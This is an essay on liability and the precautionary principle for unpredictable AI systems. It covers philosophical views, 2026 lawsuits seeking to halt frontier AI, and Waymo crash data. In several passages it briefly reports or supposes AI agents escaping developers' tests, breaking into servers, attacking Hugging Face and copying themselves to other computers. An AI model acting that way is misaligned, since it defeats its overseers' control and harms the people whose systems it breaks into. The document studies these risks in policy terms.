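Suppose one medical AI agent always recommends a fatal dose for patients with a certain rare combination of conditions, and another recommends fatal doses to patients at random. Each kills one patient in a million on average. By Steuwer's reasoning, a patient with the rare combination has a complaint against certain death, while each of the second agent's patients has a complaint against a one-in-a-million risk. The first agent's hidden fault is therefore harder to justify, even though the expected harm is the same and the second agent's next mistake is harder to predict. Testing might also reveal the dangerous combination before a patient with those conditions receives a dose.

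Philosophers could dispute whether the second agent's mistakes happen by genuine chance, because computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed procedure.

Compensation is a further difficulty for ex ante contractualists. If a patient had good reason to accept a tiny risk beforehand, it isn't clear what complaint they have if the harm occurs. Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the ex ante view fails to explain why some victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated.

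### Hansson on the right not to be exposed

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm to their health or property, although other considerations sometimes override it. Someone who wants to expose a person to such a risk must therefore justify it to that person, and showing that society as a whole benefits on balance isn't enough.

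Hansson illustrates this with a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to sacrifice one person in this way.

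A strict right against unconsented risk would forbid ordinary activities. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the residents' risk of death without their consent. If everyone had a veto, they could stop one another from driving or from heating their homes with coal. Hansson accepts this objection and looks for a workable exception. Allowing only risks that benefit the person exposed would still stop most traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip. But the pedestrian does gain from a system in which everyone may drive, so Hansson proposes that people may be exposed to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to their advantage.

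Fletcher's principle avoids the objection because it only requires compensation, so it wouldn't stop anyone from driving. Keating answers the objection by judging whole practices instead of single acts. Keating's figures imply that an American driver has about a 1-in-75 lifetime chance of dying on the road. No single trip to rent a film is worth a death, but giving up all such trips would severely disrupt ordinary life. Keating therefore accepts the practice of driving but suspects that it is still too dangerous.

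People can apply these answers to driving because they have decades of accident statistics. They have no such record for a new AI agent, so its unpredictability matters in its own right. Under Hansson's rule, a developer owes the patient a reason to believe that the agent works to the patient's advantage. The developer can't give that reason without even a rough estimate of how often the agent kills patients.

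A rough idea of the risk may be enough to justify imposing it. Suppose an agent that schedules operations saves 30 lives per million patients by speeding up treatment, and its errors cause either 1 or 19 deaths per million. The developer can tell every patient that the agent improves their chances, even without knowing which rate is correct. If the possible rates were 1 and 50, the developer could no longer promise this. With equal odds, the average would be 25.5 deaths, still fewer than the 30 lives saved. Hansson acknowledges that the rule needs further detail, and one missing detail is whether a favourable average is enough to justify the risk. Someone who insisted on a benefit even at the higher rate would be applying maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

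Whether people have consented to a risk is a separate question from whether anyone can estimate it. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug can validly consent to a danger that nobody can yet estimate, if the researchers tell them that it's unknown. Bystanders haven't consented even to well-measured risks. A developer could therefore test an agent on informed volunteers first and use the results to estimate the risk before exposing anyone else. That wouldn't work for every agent, since one that can reach the internet may harm people far outside the trial.

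### When not finding out is the fault

Ben could have had his brakes checked. Nobody can make that complaint against Ruth, and the argument from culpable ignorance rests on it. Anyone about to expose others to a possibly serious danger ought to take reasonable steps to find out how serious it is. Ben took none, so his ignorance doesn't excuse the accident that follows. In her 1983 paper *Culpable Ignorance*, the philosopher Holly Smith used the term "benighting act" for the earlier failure that leaves someone ignorant when they later do harm.

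Fletcher describes a case that shows why the earlier decision matters. In *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), Kendall was beating two fighting dogs with a stick to separate them. He backed towards Brown, raised the stick and hit him in the eye. At that moment, Kendall may have had no idea that Brown was behind him. A court could ask only whether that ignorance was excusable, or it could also ask whether Kendall should have been swinging a stick with someone nearby. Similarly, the developer of a learned system may have been unable to predict an accident but still have been wrong to release the system without testing it.

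How much someone should find out before taking a risk depends on how bad a mistake would be. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. If somebody then points it at Hansson's head and asks to pull the trigger, Hansson can reasonably refuse. The evidence hasn't changed, but a mistake would now be fatal. A week of testing might similarly be enough for a spelling checker but far too little for an agent that prescribes drugs.

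The argument from culpable ignorance counts unpredictability itself against a developer, but only when the developer could reasonably have reduced it. Suppose Ben's car has a new type of brake that no mechanic knows how to inspect. Ben can't be blamed for skipping an impossible check. He might still be wrong to drive when he knows he can't tell how dangerous it is, depending on the purpose of the trip and how bad an accident could be. Taking a dying passenger to hospital would be easier to defend than going to rent a film. The argument is therefore much stronger against a developer that skipped an available test than against one whose system nobody yet knows how to test.

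The argument doesn't show that Ben is worse than Ruth. If Ruth could afford new brakes and keeps driving without them, she disregards other people more plainly than Ben does. The argument also doesn't determine how much a developer must spend on investigating the risk. If a test costs more than it is worth under the Hand formula, someone who thinks the developer should still run it needs a further reason, such as Keating's principle about life and limb.

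### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could leave nobody responsible for the harm they do. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict, and holding either responsible would then be unfair. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, and thought society would have to accept it or stop using such machines.

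The usual reply is that someone chose to release the machine. Ben can control whether he drives, even though he can't control when his worn brakes fail. A developer likewise decides when to release a system and what to let it do, and Abungu's argument about abstraction choices extends this responsibility to the design. But releasing a system can be justified, as with the hospital scheduling agent that prevents more deaths than it causes.

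Even then, the developer may owe compensation. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a captain kept a ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolhardy, but still made the ship's owner pay. Fletcher explains the result by the one-sided risk the ship posed to the dock. The same reasoning could make a developer pay for harm from a justified release, even if nobody is to blame.

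## The precautionary principle

Compensation can't help someone who has died, and a big enough disaster could leave nobody able to pay. Supporters of the precautionary principle want protection before the developer releases the system. The idea spread from environmental policy, where regulators often had to decide about a chemical long before scientists agreed on what it did. The principle has several versions, with very different consequences for an unpredictable AI system.

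### Three versions and their texts

Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, distinguished three versions of the precautionary principle. In the mildest, uncertainty doesn't justify inaction. Governments adopted this version in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", they may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one argument for delay but doesn't require any particular measure.

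The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, sets out a stronger version of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. Unlike the Rio Declaration, it does not require the damage to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective.

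The strongest version of the precautionary principle requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement assigns the burden of proof this way. Under the UN's World Charter for Nature (1982), activities should not go ahead when people don't fully understand their possible harmful effects.

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that manages a regional power grid. In simulations, an earlier version twice cut power to a whole city, and the engineers never learned why. The new version has finished every simulation without a blackout, but nobody knows whether the fault is still there.

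| Version | What it would require before release |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty is no excuse for inaction | The regulator can't reject a cheap precaution, such as a manual override, merely because nobody has proved that the fault remains. |
| Uncertainty justifies action | The company must take some precaution, which could be anything from an override to a year of supervised trials. |
| The proponent must prove safety | The agent stays off the grid until the company shows that it is safe. |

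The mildest version of the precautionary principle adds little to negligence law, because the Hand formula already includes the chance that a fault exists, even when the fault is unlikely.

The strongest version of the precautionary principle would treat unpredictable systems more strictly, because a developer that knows less has more to prove. How much more depends on the standard of proof. No finite number of trials can show that an agent will never fail, so a regulator who demanded certainty would ban every learned system. Drug regulators don't demand certainty. In the United States, companies must show through trials that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it, but "safe" means that the benefits justify the known risks, and some approved drugs occasionally kill people.

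European judges have also limited how speculative a threat regulators can act on. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists hadn't established that its use made human infections harder to treat. But it held that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Two unexplained blackouts in simulation would probably justify some precaution, while a bare suggestion that neural networks might do anything would not.

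### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted the mild version as sensible but criticized the strong ones. He argued that the strong versions give no guidance, because they forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. This differs from the usual complaint that they are too cautious.

A rule against any choice that might cause serious harm forbids both releasing the grid agent and keeping it off the grid. If the company releases it, a city may lose power, and the company can't prove that it won't. If the regulator keeps it off the grid, the human operators who remain in charge may react too slowly to prevent a blackout that the agent would have stopped. The regulator can't prove that this won't happen either. Sunstein gives similar examples from older technologies. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn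 more coal, and a slow drug regulator protects patients from bad drugs while depriving them of good ones.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Vivid events come to mind easily, and people dislike losing what they have more than they dislike missing a gain. An AI agent that breaks into a government website makes the news, but nobody can identify the patient who would have lived if a hospital had adopted a scheduling agent a year earlier.

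A defender could reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. American tort law makes a similar distinction, since it generally imposes no duty to rescue strangers. By this reasoning, the company does wrong if its agent blacks out a city, but not if it keeps a useful agent to itself. The reply gives the principle some content for developers, but it is less convincing for a regulator, whose job is to protect the public from blackouts whoever causes them.

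### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, answered the objection by restricting the principle to a small set of cases. In those cases, people should follow maximin and guard against the worst outcome. Gardiner took the conditions from John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities.
- They care little for what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
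- The other options have outcomes that they can hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched ones.

An example from the economist John Harsanyi shows why the second condition is needed. Someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that they would have to fly to. The plane might crash, so maximin favours the dull job, which almost anyone would find absurd. Gardiner's principle doesn't apply, because the better job is worth a great deal to the person choosing, and also because airlines have good statistics on crashes.

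Releasing a frontier model could meet the first condition, at least for catastrophes. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. That is an informed personal judgement, since there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a failure rate. The condition isn't met for ordinary errors, such as mishandled refunds, because a developer can collect plenty of data on them.

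The third condition also holds for some outcomes, since hardly anyone would accept human extinction. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests make loss of control seem more realistic than it did a few years ago, although breaking into a company's servers falls far short of ending civilisation.

The second condition, that there is little to gain, is much harder to meet. About 60 million people die each year. If a new model would bring forward medical treatments that prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 600,000 more deaths. The patients who need those treatments would not agree that there was little to gain, but someone already living comfortably might, so whether the condition is met depends on whose gains count. Fairness towards people at risk from the model doesn't settle whose gains count, because patients waiting for a treatment are at risk too.

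The loss from delaying a model depends heavily on the length of the delay. If a company postpones a slightly improved coding model by a month, its customers keep using the old one and lose little. An indefinite halt would give up the benefits of all future models. The second condition is therefore plausible for short delays to small upgrades, but implausible for a permanent ban unless the expected benefits of AI are much smaller than developers think.

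Caution must also guarantee the minimum. If one company holds back a model and a competitor releases a similar one a month later, the public faces much the same worst case. A single developer can guarantee the minimum only against dangers its own system would create, such as an escape during testing. Guarding against dangers that any frontier model might create would require a rule covering every capable developer.

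Even where all the conditions hold, Gardiner's principle may change few decisions. When people have little to gain and a lot to lose, a calculation of expected harm will usually favour caution as well. The principle matters most when the probabilities are so unreliable that nobody can make the calculation.

### Steel's proportionality

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) kept the principle broader and restricted how people apply it. Any version needs to specify how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution should follow. Steel also requires the precaution to be proportional, which means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the consistent precaution with the fewest bad effects.

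Consistency directly answers Sunstein. Suppose a legislature bars companies from any activity that could cause a catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way. The rule would stop frontier development if researchers could describe a plausible route from a new model to a catastrophe. The legislature must then apply the same rule to the halt. Stopping American companies might leave hospitals and power stations without the best defensive tools while attackers abroad kept improving theirs. If the route from the halt to a catastrophe is equally plausible, the rule forbids the halt too, and the legislature has to demand better evidence or choose a milder precaution. If that route is much more speculative, the rule allows the halt.

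Milder precautions more easily pass the test of not risking a catastrophe themselves. Nobody has described how disconnecting a laboratory's test machines from the internet could plausibly cause one. Under the efficiency requirement, a developer that could prevent escapes this way should do so and keep testing, because stopping all tests would sacrifice more without preventing more escapes.

Steel's approach makes precaution workable, but much of the dispute is then about which threats count as "plausible". Someone must judge whether a rogue model or a foreign attacker is the better-supported threat, which brings rough probability estimates back into a principle meant for cases without them. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because it is easier to judge that one danger has some evidence behind it and another has none than to put a number on either.

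### Irreversible choices and learning

Waiting may be worthwhile simply because people will know more later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area. A government that preserves the area this year can still develop it next year, but it can't restore the wilderness after building there. Arrow and Fisher showed that if the government will learn more about the value of wilderness in the meantime, it should be more reluctant to build than the average estimates alone would suggest, even if it isn't averse to risk.

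A developer faces a similar choice when it decides whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Once other people have copied the weights, the developer can't recall them. Suppose the model would bring $100 million of benefits a year for two years, but there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that would do $600 million of damage a year. The expected harm is then $60 million a year. Suppose also that a year of research would show for certain whether the flaw exists. The table shows expected benefits minus expected harm.

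| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $40 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | $0 | $40 million | $40 million |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, publish only if there is no flaw | $0 | $90 million | $90 million |

If the developer expected to learn nothing, it should publish now, because waiting would only lose a year of benefits. If it expects to learn, waiting is better, because in the second year it has a 90% chance of collecting $100 million and no chance of causing damage. Waiting is worth $50 million more with learning than without it, a difference economists call quasi-option value. This resembles the value of a single test, except that the developer gets the answer by leaving the decision open.

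A developer that can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access has a better choice than any of these. It can release the model now and withdraw it after a year if the flaw appears. That is worth $40 million in the first year and $90 million in the second, or $130 million in total. The example therefore supports caution about publishing the weights, but it doesn't support delaying the model's release.

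The prospect of learning from use can even justify a release that would otherwise be too dangerous. Suppose the chance of a flaw rises to 20%, so that the expected harm is $120 million a year, and the flaw shows up only in real use. If the developer cannot learn from use, it should never release the model, because each year would do an expected $20 million more harm than good. If it can learn, it can release the model on its own servers, accept an expected $20 million loss in the first year, and expect an $80 million gain in the second, for a total expected gain of $60 million. The people injured in the first year might reasonably object to being used to test the model.

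The result also depends on the developer being able to withdraw the model. If a flawed agent could copy itself to other people's computers during the first year, switching off the developer's servers wouldn't end the damage. In the 10% case, if withdrawal did nothing to stop the damage, the $130 million would fall to $80 million, the same as for publishing the weights, and waiting to learn the truth would again be best.

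In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found a subtler reason why learning doesn't always favour caution. They modelled a society whose consumption adds to a lasting stock of pollution, while scientists gradually learn how harmful the pollution is. The prospect of better knowledge makes it worthwhile to keep options open, so society should consume less now. But better knowledge will also leave people better off, because they can respond well to whatever they discover, so they have less reason to make sacrifices now. Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. For one standard family of preferences, the expectation of learning favours caution only if relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike risk, is below 1. Many economists assume higher values. Being unable to reverse past pollution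 strengthens the case for caution.

These arguments don't depend on a precautionary rule. Every figure in the example is an ordinary expected value, so someone who thinks care should depend on expected harm can accept the whole calculation. It would be a mistake to compare only "release now" with "never release" and leave out the option to wait. It would be equally mistaken to treat every delay as reversible, because people who die during a year's wait don't benefit from a later release.

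### Asking courts for a halt

In autumn 2026, two groups of plaintiffs asked American courts to stop companies from developing new models. Florida's June lawsuit over ChatGPT had sought an order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. On 28 September, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested a temporary injunction against developing new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The injunction would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT.

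Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes Florida's call for "third-party approved safety guardrails". This is close to the strongest version of the precautionary principle, because OpenAI would have to satisfy a third party before it could continue. It is more flexible than a permanent ban, and potentially more efficient in Steel's sense, provided someone can specify what the third party should approve.

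Florida's motion quotes Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board and had warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". It also cites the attack on Hugging Face and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) says that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. Florida attributes this to luck, writing that "only by the grace of the Almighty" had no OpenAI agent yet compromised a water supply or shut down a power grid.

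OpenAI replied publicly that companies' own efforts are the starting point for safe development, and that it wants to work with states on policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It had already announced that it would pause training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. Gardiner's principle gives some support to the call for industry-wide policies, since a halt at OpenAI alone wouldn't guarantee much if its competitors carried on. The call is a weaker answer to the danger of escapes from OpenAI's own tests. Florida's motion was still pending on 13 November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

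The other demand covers more of the industry. On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They cite California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

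Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies didn't immediately respond. None had filed an answer in court by 13 November. In earlier lawsuits over chatbots, AI companies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech, and that the federal law shielding online platforms also limits their own liability, according to *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of New York Times reporting. It is unclear how either defence would apply to an agent that breaks into someone's computer.

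Eight states made a narrower demand in October. Claims Journal reports that they want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. There is no agreed way to verify such alignment, so the order could amount to a ban.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the opposite complaint. In September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued four AI companies in federal court in California, alleging that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow development and that this would give subscribers less for their money. The case illustrates Sunstein's point that slowing down also harms people, though a less valuable subscription is a small loss compared with a catastrophe.

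A Florida court ordinarily grants a temporary injunction only if the party asking for it shows that irreparable harm is likely, that damages wouldn't be an adequate remedy, that it has a substantial likelihood of winning the case, and that the order would serve the public interest. Judges therefore don't start from the strongest version of the principle, and Florida must persuade a judge of the danger before OpenAI would have to satisfy an outside reviewer.

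English judges are also reluctant to stop an activity before it has injured anyone. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer asked the court to stop a chemical company from piling up waste near a river, because poisonous liquid would seep out of the heap within a few years. The judge refused, partly because someone might discover how to make the liquid harmless before it began to flow. That reasoning suits a danger that develops slowly and visibly, unlike the attack on Hugging Face.

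## The case against: care should follow expected harm

A judge who stops a company from releasing an AI system also prevents whatever good the system would have done. People who think care should follow expected harm alone take that loss seriously. They think a developer owes the precautions the Hand formula requires, and owes nothing extra just because its system is hard to predict. They can agree that agent B's developer should test more than agent A's, but they treat unpredictability only as evidence of danger. Once the developers have made the best estimates they reasonably can, they think two agents with the same expected harm deserve the same caution.

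### Surprising behaviour and harmful behaviour

A predictable system can do a great deal of damage. Suppose a program that sets insulin doses always gives children 10% too much. A songwriting program may never write the same tune twice, but the worst it usually produces is a bad song. If the standard of care rose with unpredictability, the songwriting program would need more testing than the insulin program.

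Customers often want output they can't predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance, yet it accepts that people use AI partly because its output is original and unpredictable. In one of its examples, a company asks a language model for a marketing speech and hopes for something unexpected. The company needs to know whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade people to buy the product, but it doesn't need to predict the wording.

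A sensible version of the stricter rule would therefore ignore harmless variation in an AI's behavior and count only uncertainty about harm. To apply it, someone would first have to estimate the expected harm, which the Hand formula already requires.

### The cost of keeping familiar dangers

A stricter rule for new kinds of failure can keep a worse but familiar practice in place. Driverless taxis are the best-documented example. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer over the full distance.

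Waymo has an interest in these figures, but an independent comparison also favors its cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

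The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer thinks robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). If that means at least ten times safer, Waymo meets the standard for serious injuries, which it says its cars cut by 95%, but not for injuries of all kinds, where its cars are between five and six times safer. A regulator who required a tenfold improvement in both would have kept the cars off the road. If people had driven Waymo's miles instead, there would have been about 841 more injury crashes.

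Delay does similar harm. When its fleet was driving a little over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, delaying a fleet of that size by a year would lead to about 46 more such crashes. This assumes people would otherwise have driven the same miles, but some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home. The objection applies to any rule that delays a useful system, so it is broader than Ramakrishnan's complaint that strict liability makes developers pay for harm while other people enjoy much of the benefit.

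In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association, complains that the public has long applied a double standard, expecting automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds the same habit throughout the history of technology, from the printing press to the elevator. People marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws that protect established companies and discourage experiments. Dickinson would govern new technology mostly through general principles such as those of tort law.

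This history is a reason to distrust alarm about new machines, but it can't show that any particular alarm is mistaken. Manufacturers sold asbestos for decades before courts made them pay for the disease it caused. The public may have had good reason to turn against some driverless cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full IIHS study, describes two crashes that each helped to end a company's programme. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a vehicle from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, later dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Nobody outside those companies can say whether their cars were safer than human drivers overall, because Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data for a comparison. Anyone who wants care to follow expected harm should want regulators to require every operator to publish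 this data.

### One standard for erratic people

People are unpredictable too. The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. Courts still judge them all by what a reasonable driver would do.

In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner on her third driving lesson hit a lamp post and broke her instructor's kneecap. The English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver, which nobody could expect a beginner to meet. In *Hammontree v. Jenner* (1971), a driver with epilepsy had a seizure and crashed into a bicycle shop, injuring one of its owners. He had been taking medication and hadn't had a seizure in more than a decade. The owners argued that he should be strictly liable, but a California appeals court applied the negligence standard, and he won.

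A uniform standard can still require more work from some people than from others. A learner needs more practice to drive competently, and a driver with epilepsy needs to take medication that other drivers don't. Likewise, the developer of an erratic agent has to do more to meet the same standard, which is consistent with the expected-harm view.

Jurors know roughly what an ordinary driver can do, and most of them drive, but they have no similar picture of an ordinary AI agent. The comparison is weaker in this respect, because jurors need outside evidence of what a reasonable developer could have achieved.

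### Counting the same danger twice

The estimate of 10 failures per million tasks for agent B already includes the possibility that B is the bad version, because it averages B's two possible rates, 1 and 19. A regulator who adds a penalty for uncertainty counts that possibility twice.

Suppose the regulator multiplies the expected harm of any poorly understood agent by 1.5. A monitoring tool that stops half of B's failures prevents $500,000 of expected harm, but the regulator would count it as $750,000. If the tool cost $700,000, B's developer would have to buy it, spending $200,000 more than the expected harm it prevents. A's developer could reasonably refuse the same tool at the same price.

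Safety margins can also pile up without anyone noticing. If B's engineers had already rounded the rate up from 10 to 15 to be cautious, the regulator's multiplier would raise it to 22.5, which is higher than B's worst-case failure rate.

The argument depends on the harm having been estimated properly. If B's developer had assumed that B was the good version, correcting the estimate would count the danger for the first time. An extra margin may also be a practical way to correct for developers who routinely underestimate harm, although it would penalise those who estimate it honestly.

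### What Waymo owed on the freeway

Waymo's record became a test of these arguments in November 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

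On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every other market. It had already paused them in May, after similar incidents, and in June it reported to the federal government more than a dozen intrusions into closed work zones. It brought the rides back gradually from late July, but its corrections hadn't solved the problem.

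Waymo's record is strong evidence about city driving but weak evidence about a closed freeway lane, so the 82% figure can't show whether the order was right. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets, and its cars didn't make driverless freeway trips during the period that IIHS studied. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

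A good average safety record also would not excuse Waymo from fixing a known fault, because the Hand formula applies to each precaution separately. A surgeon who saves more patients than any colleague is still careless if they leave a sponge inside one. After May, Waymo knew that its cars sometimes entered closed work zones, where they might hit someone. If it could have routed them around reported closures with little burden, it had a duty to do so, however safe the cars were elsewhere.

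Whether Waymo also had a duty to halt completely depends on figures that nobody has published. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles, and Waymo's cars have 0.4 outside work zones but also enter a closed work zone twice per million miles.

| Policy | Injury crashes per million miles if 1 intrusion in 10 injures someone | If 1 in 2 does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the service unchanged | 0.6 | 1.4 |
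| Halt it, so people drive instead | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Keep it, but avoid all work zones | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A halt increases injuries overall in the first case and reduces them in the second. Avoiding work zones is better than either, if Waymo can do it reliably. Its earlier corrections had failed, which gave California some reason to doubt that it could.

Someone who favors a negligence standard would look at how Waymo tested its corrections before it resumed service, and would not assume the tests were careless because of the November incidents. Strict liability would give Waymo a reason to prevent injuries, but a court would have no damages to award if nobody was hurt.

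Keating's principle favours the road workers, because a slower trip for passengers isn't comparable to a worker's death. But Keating would also have to consider the people whom human drivers would injure on the same freeways during a halt.

California's order comes closest to the precautionary principle. Waymo can't resume freeway service until it shows that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The order is fairly narrow, since Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. Someone who cares only about expected harm could support it as a temporary measure while Waymo gathers better evidence.

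### Replies about unreliable estimates

Critics answer that estimates of expected harm are least reliable for the systems that are hardest to predict. Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of its past miles may be weak evidence about the cars now on the road. Robotaxis also often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are at risk. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars have driven only on urban roads the company had already mapped. A construction closure may mean the road no longer matches the map.

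The choice of measure makes a large difference too. In San Francisco, Waymo reports that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more, though from a small sample. These figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict one another, but a regulator who relied on just one could reach a very different conclusion.

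All of this is a good reason to collect more data, widen the range of possible failure rates and correct for known biases. Each of those steps improves the estimate of expected harm, so anyone who argues for them accepts that care should follow expected harm. The disagreement is more fundamental only if nobody can defend any estimate at all.

### Replies about shared faults and hidden ones

Copies of one model can also fail together. Three Waymo cars entered the same closure on the same day, whereas one driver's drowsiness doesn't make other drivers drowsy. A person who drove into a dozen closed work zones would probably lose their licence. But Waymo says its software has driven for the equivalent of more than 300 human lifetimes, although many of those miles were on city streets, where the cars couldn't make this mistake.

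Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing on any day. The expected number of crashes is one a day, whether the cars crash independently or all together about once every thousand days. But 1,000 crashes in one day could overwhelm ambulances and hospitals, so more of the injured would die. A proper estimate includes those extra deaths, so this part of the reply also refines the expected-harm view. Shared faults come from copying, so even a thousand copies of a perfectly understood program can fail together, though a single update may repair them all.

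The last reply is that people can't protect themselves from failures they don't recognise. Other drivers keep their distance from a car weaving across its lane, but a robotaxi may give no warning before it enters a work zone. Suppose one car fails on 10 trips per million, always in fog, and another fails just as often but at random. If passengers know the first car fails in fog and half of them wait for it to clear, that car's failures fall to 5 per million planned trips, while the second car's stay at 10.

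Predictability does make the first car safer here, but it does so by reducing expected harm. The first car's developer should therefore tell passengers about the fog. Reimer similarly wants companies to be open about their cars' limits so that passengers know how far to trust the cars. Warning passengers does much less to protect a road worker, who doesn't choose when the car sets out.

Someone could accept all these corrections and still think that B's developer owes more care than A's. They would have to explain why a wider range of possible outcomes matters even when the average is the same, or what a developer should do when it can't defend any estimate of the average.

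## Whether uncertainty calls for care beyond expected harm

The spread of B's possible failure rates makes no difference to a decision-maker who cares only about average losses. The fair price for covering a $100,000 loss on one task is $1, whether A or B does the task. It would still be $1 if B's possible rates were 9 and 11 per million tasks, or 0 and 20, instead of 1 and 19, because the expected loss depends only on the average rate.

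This holds only if B's developer can't learn more. If the developer can still run a useful test, the spread of possible rates affects the test's value. So suppose the developer has run every worthwhile test and still doesn't know whether the rate is 1 or 19.

### Aversion to unknown odds

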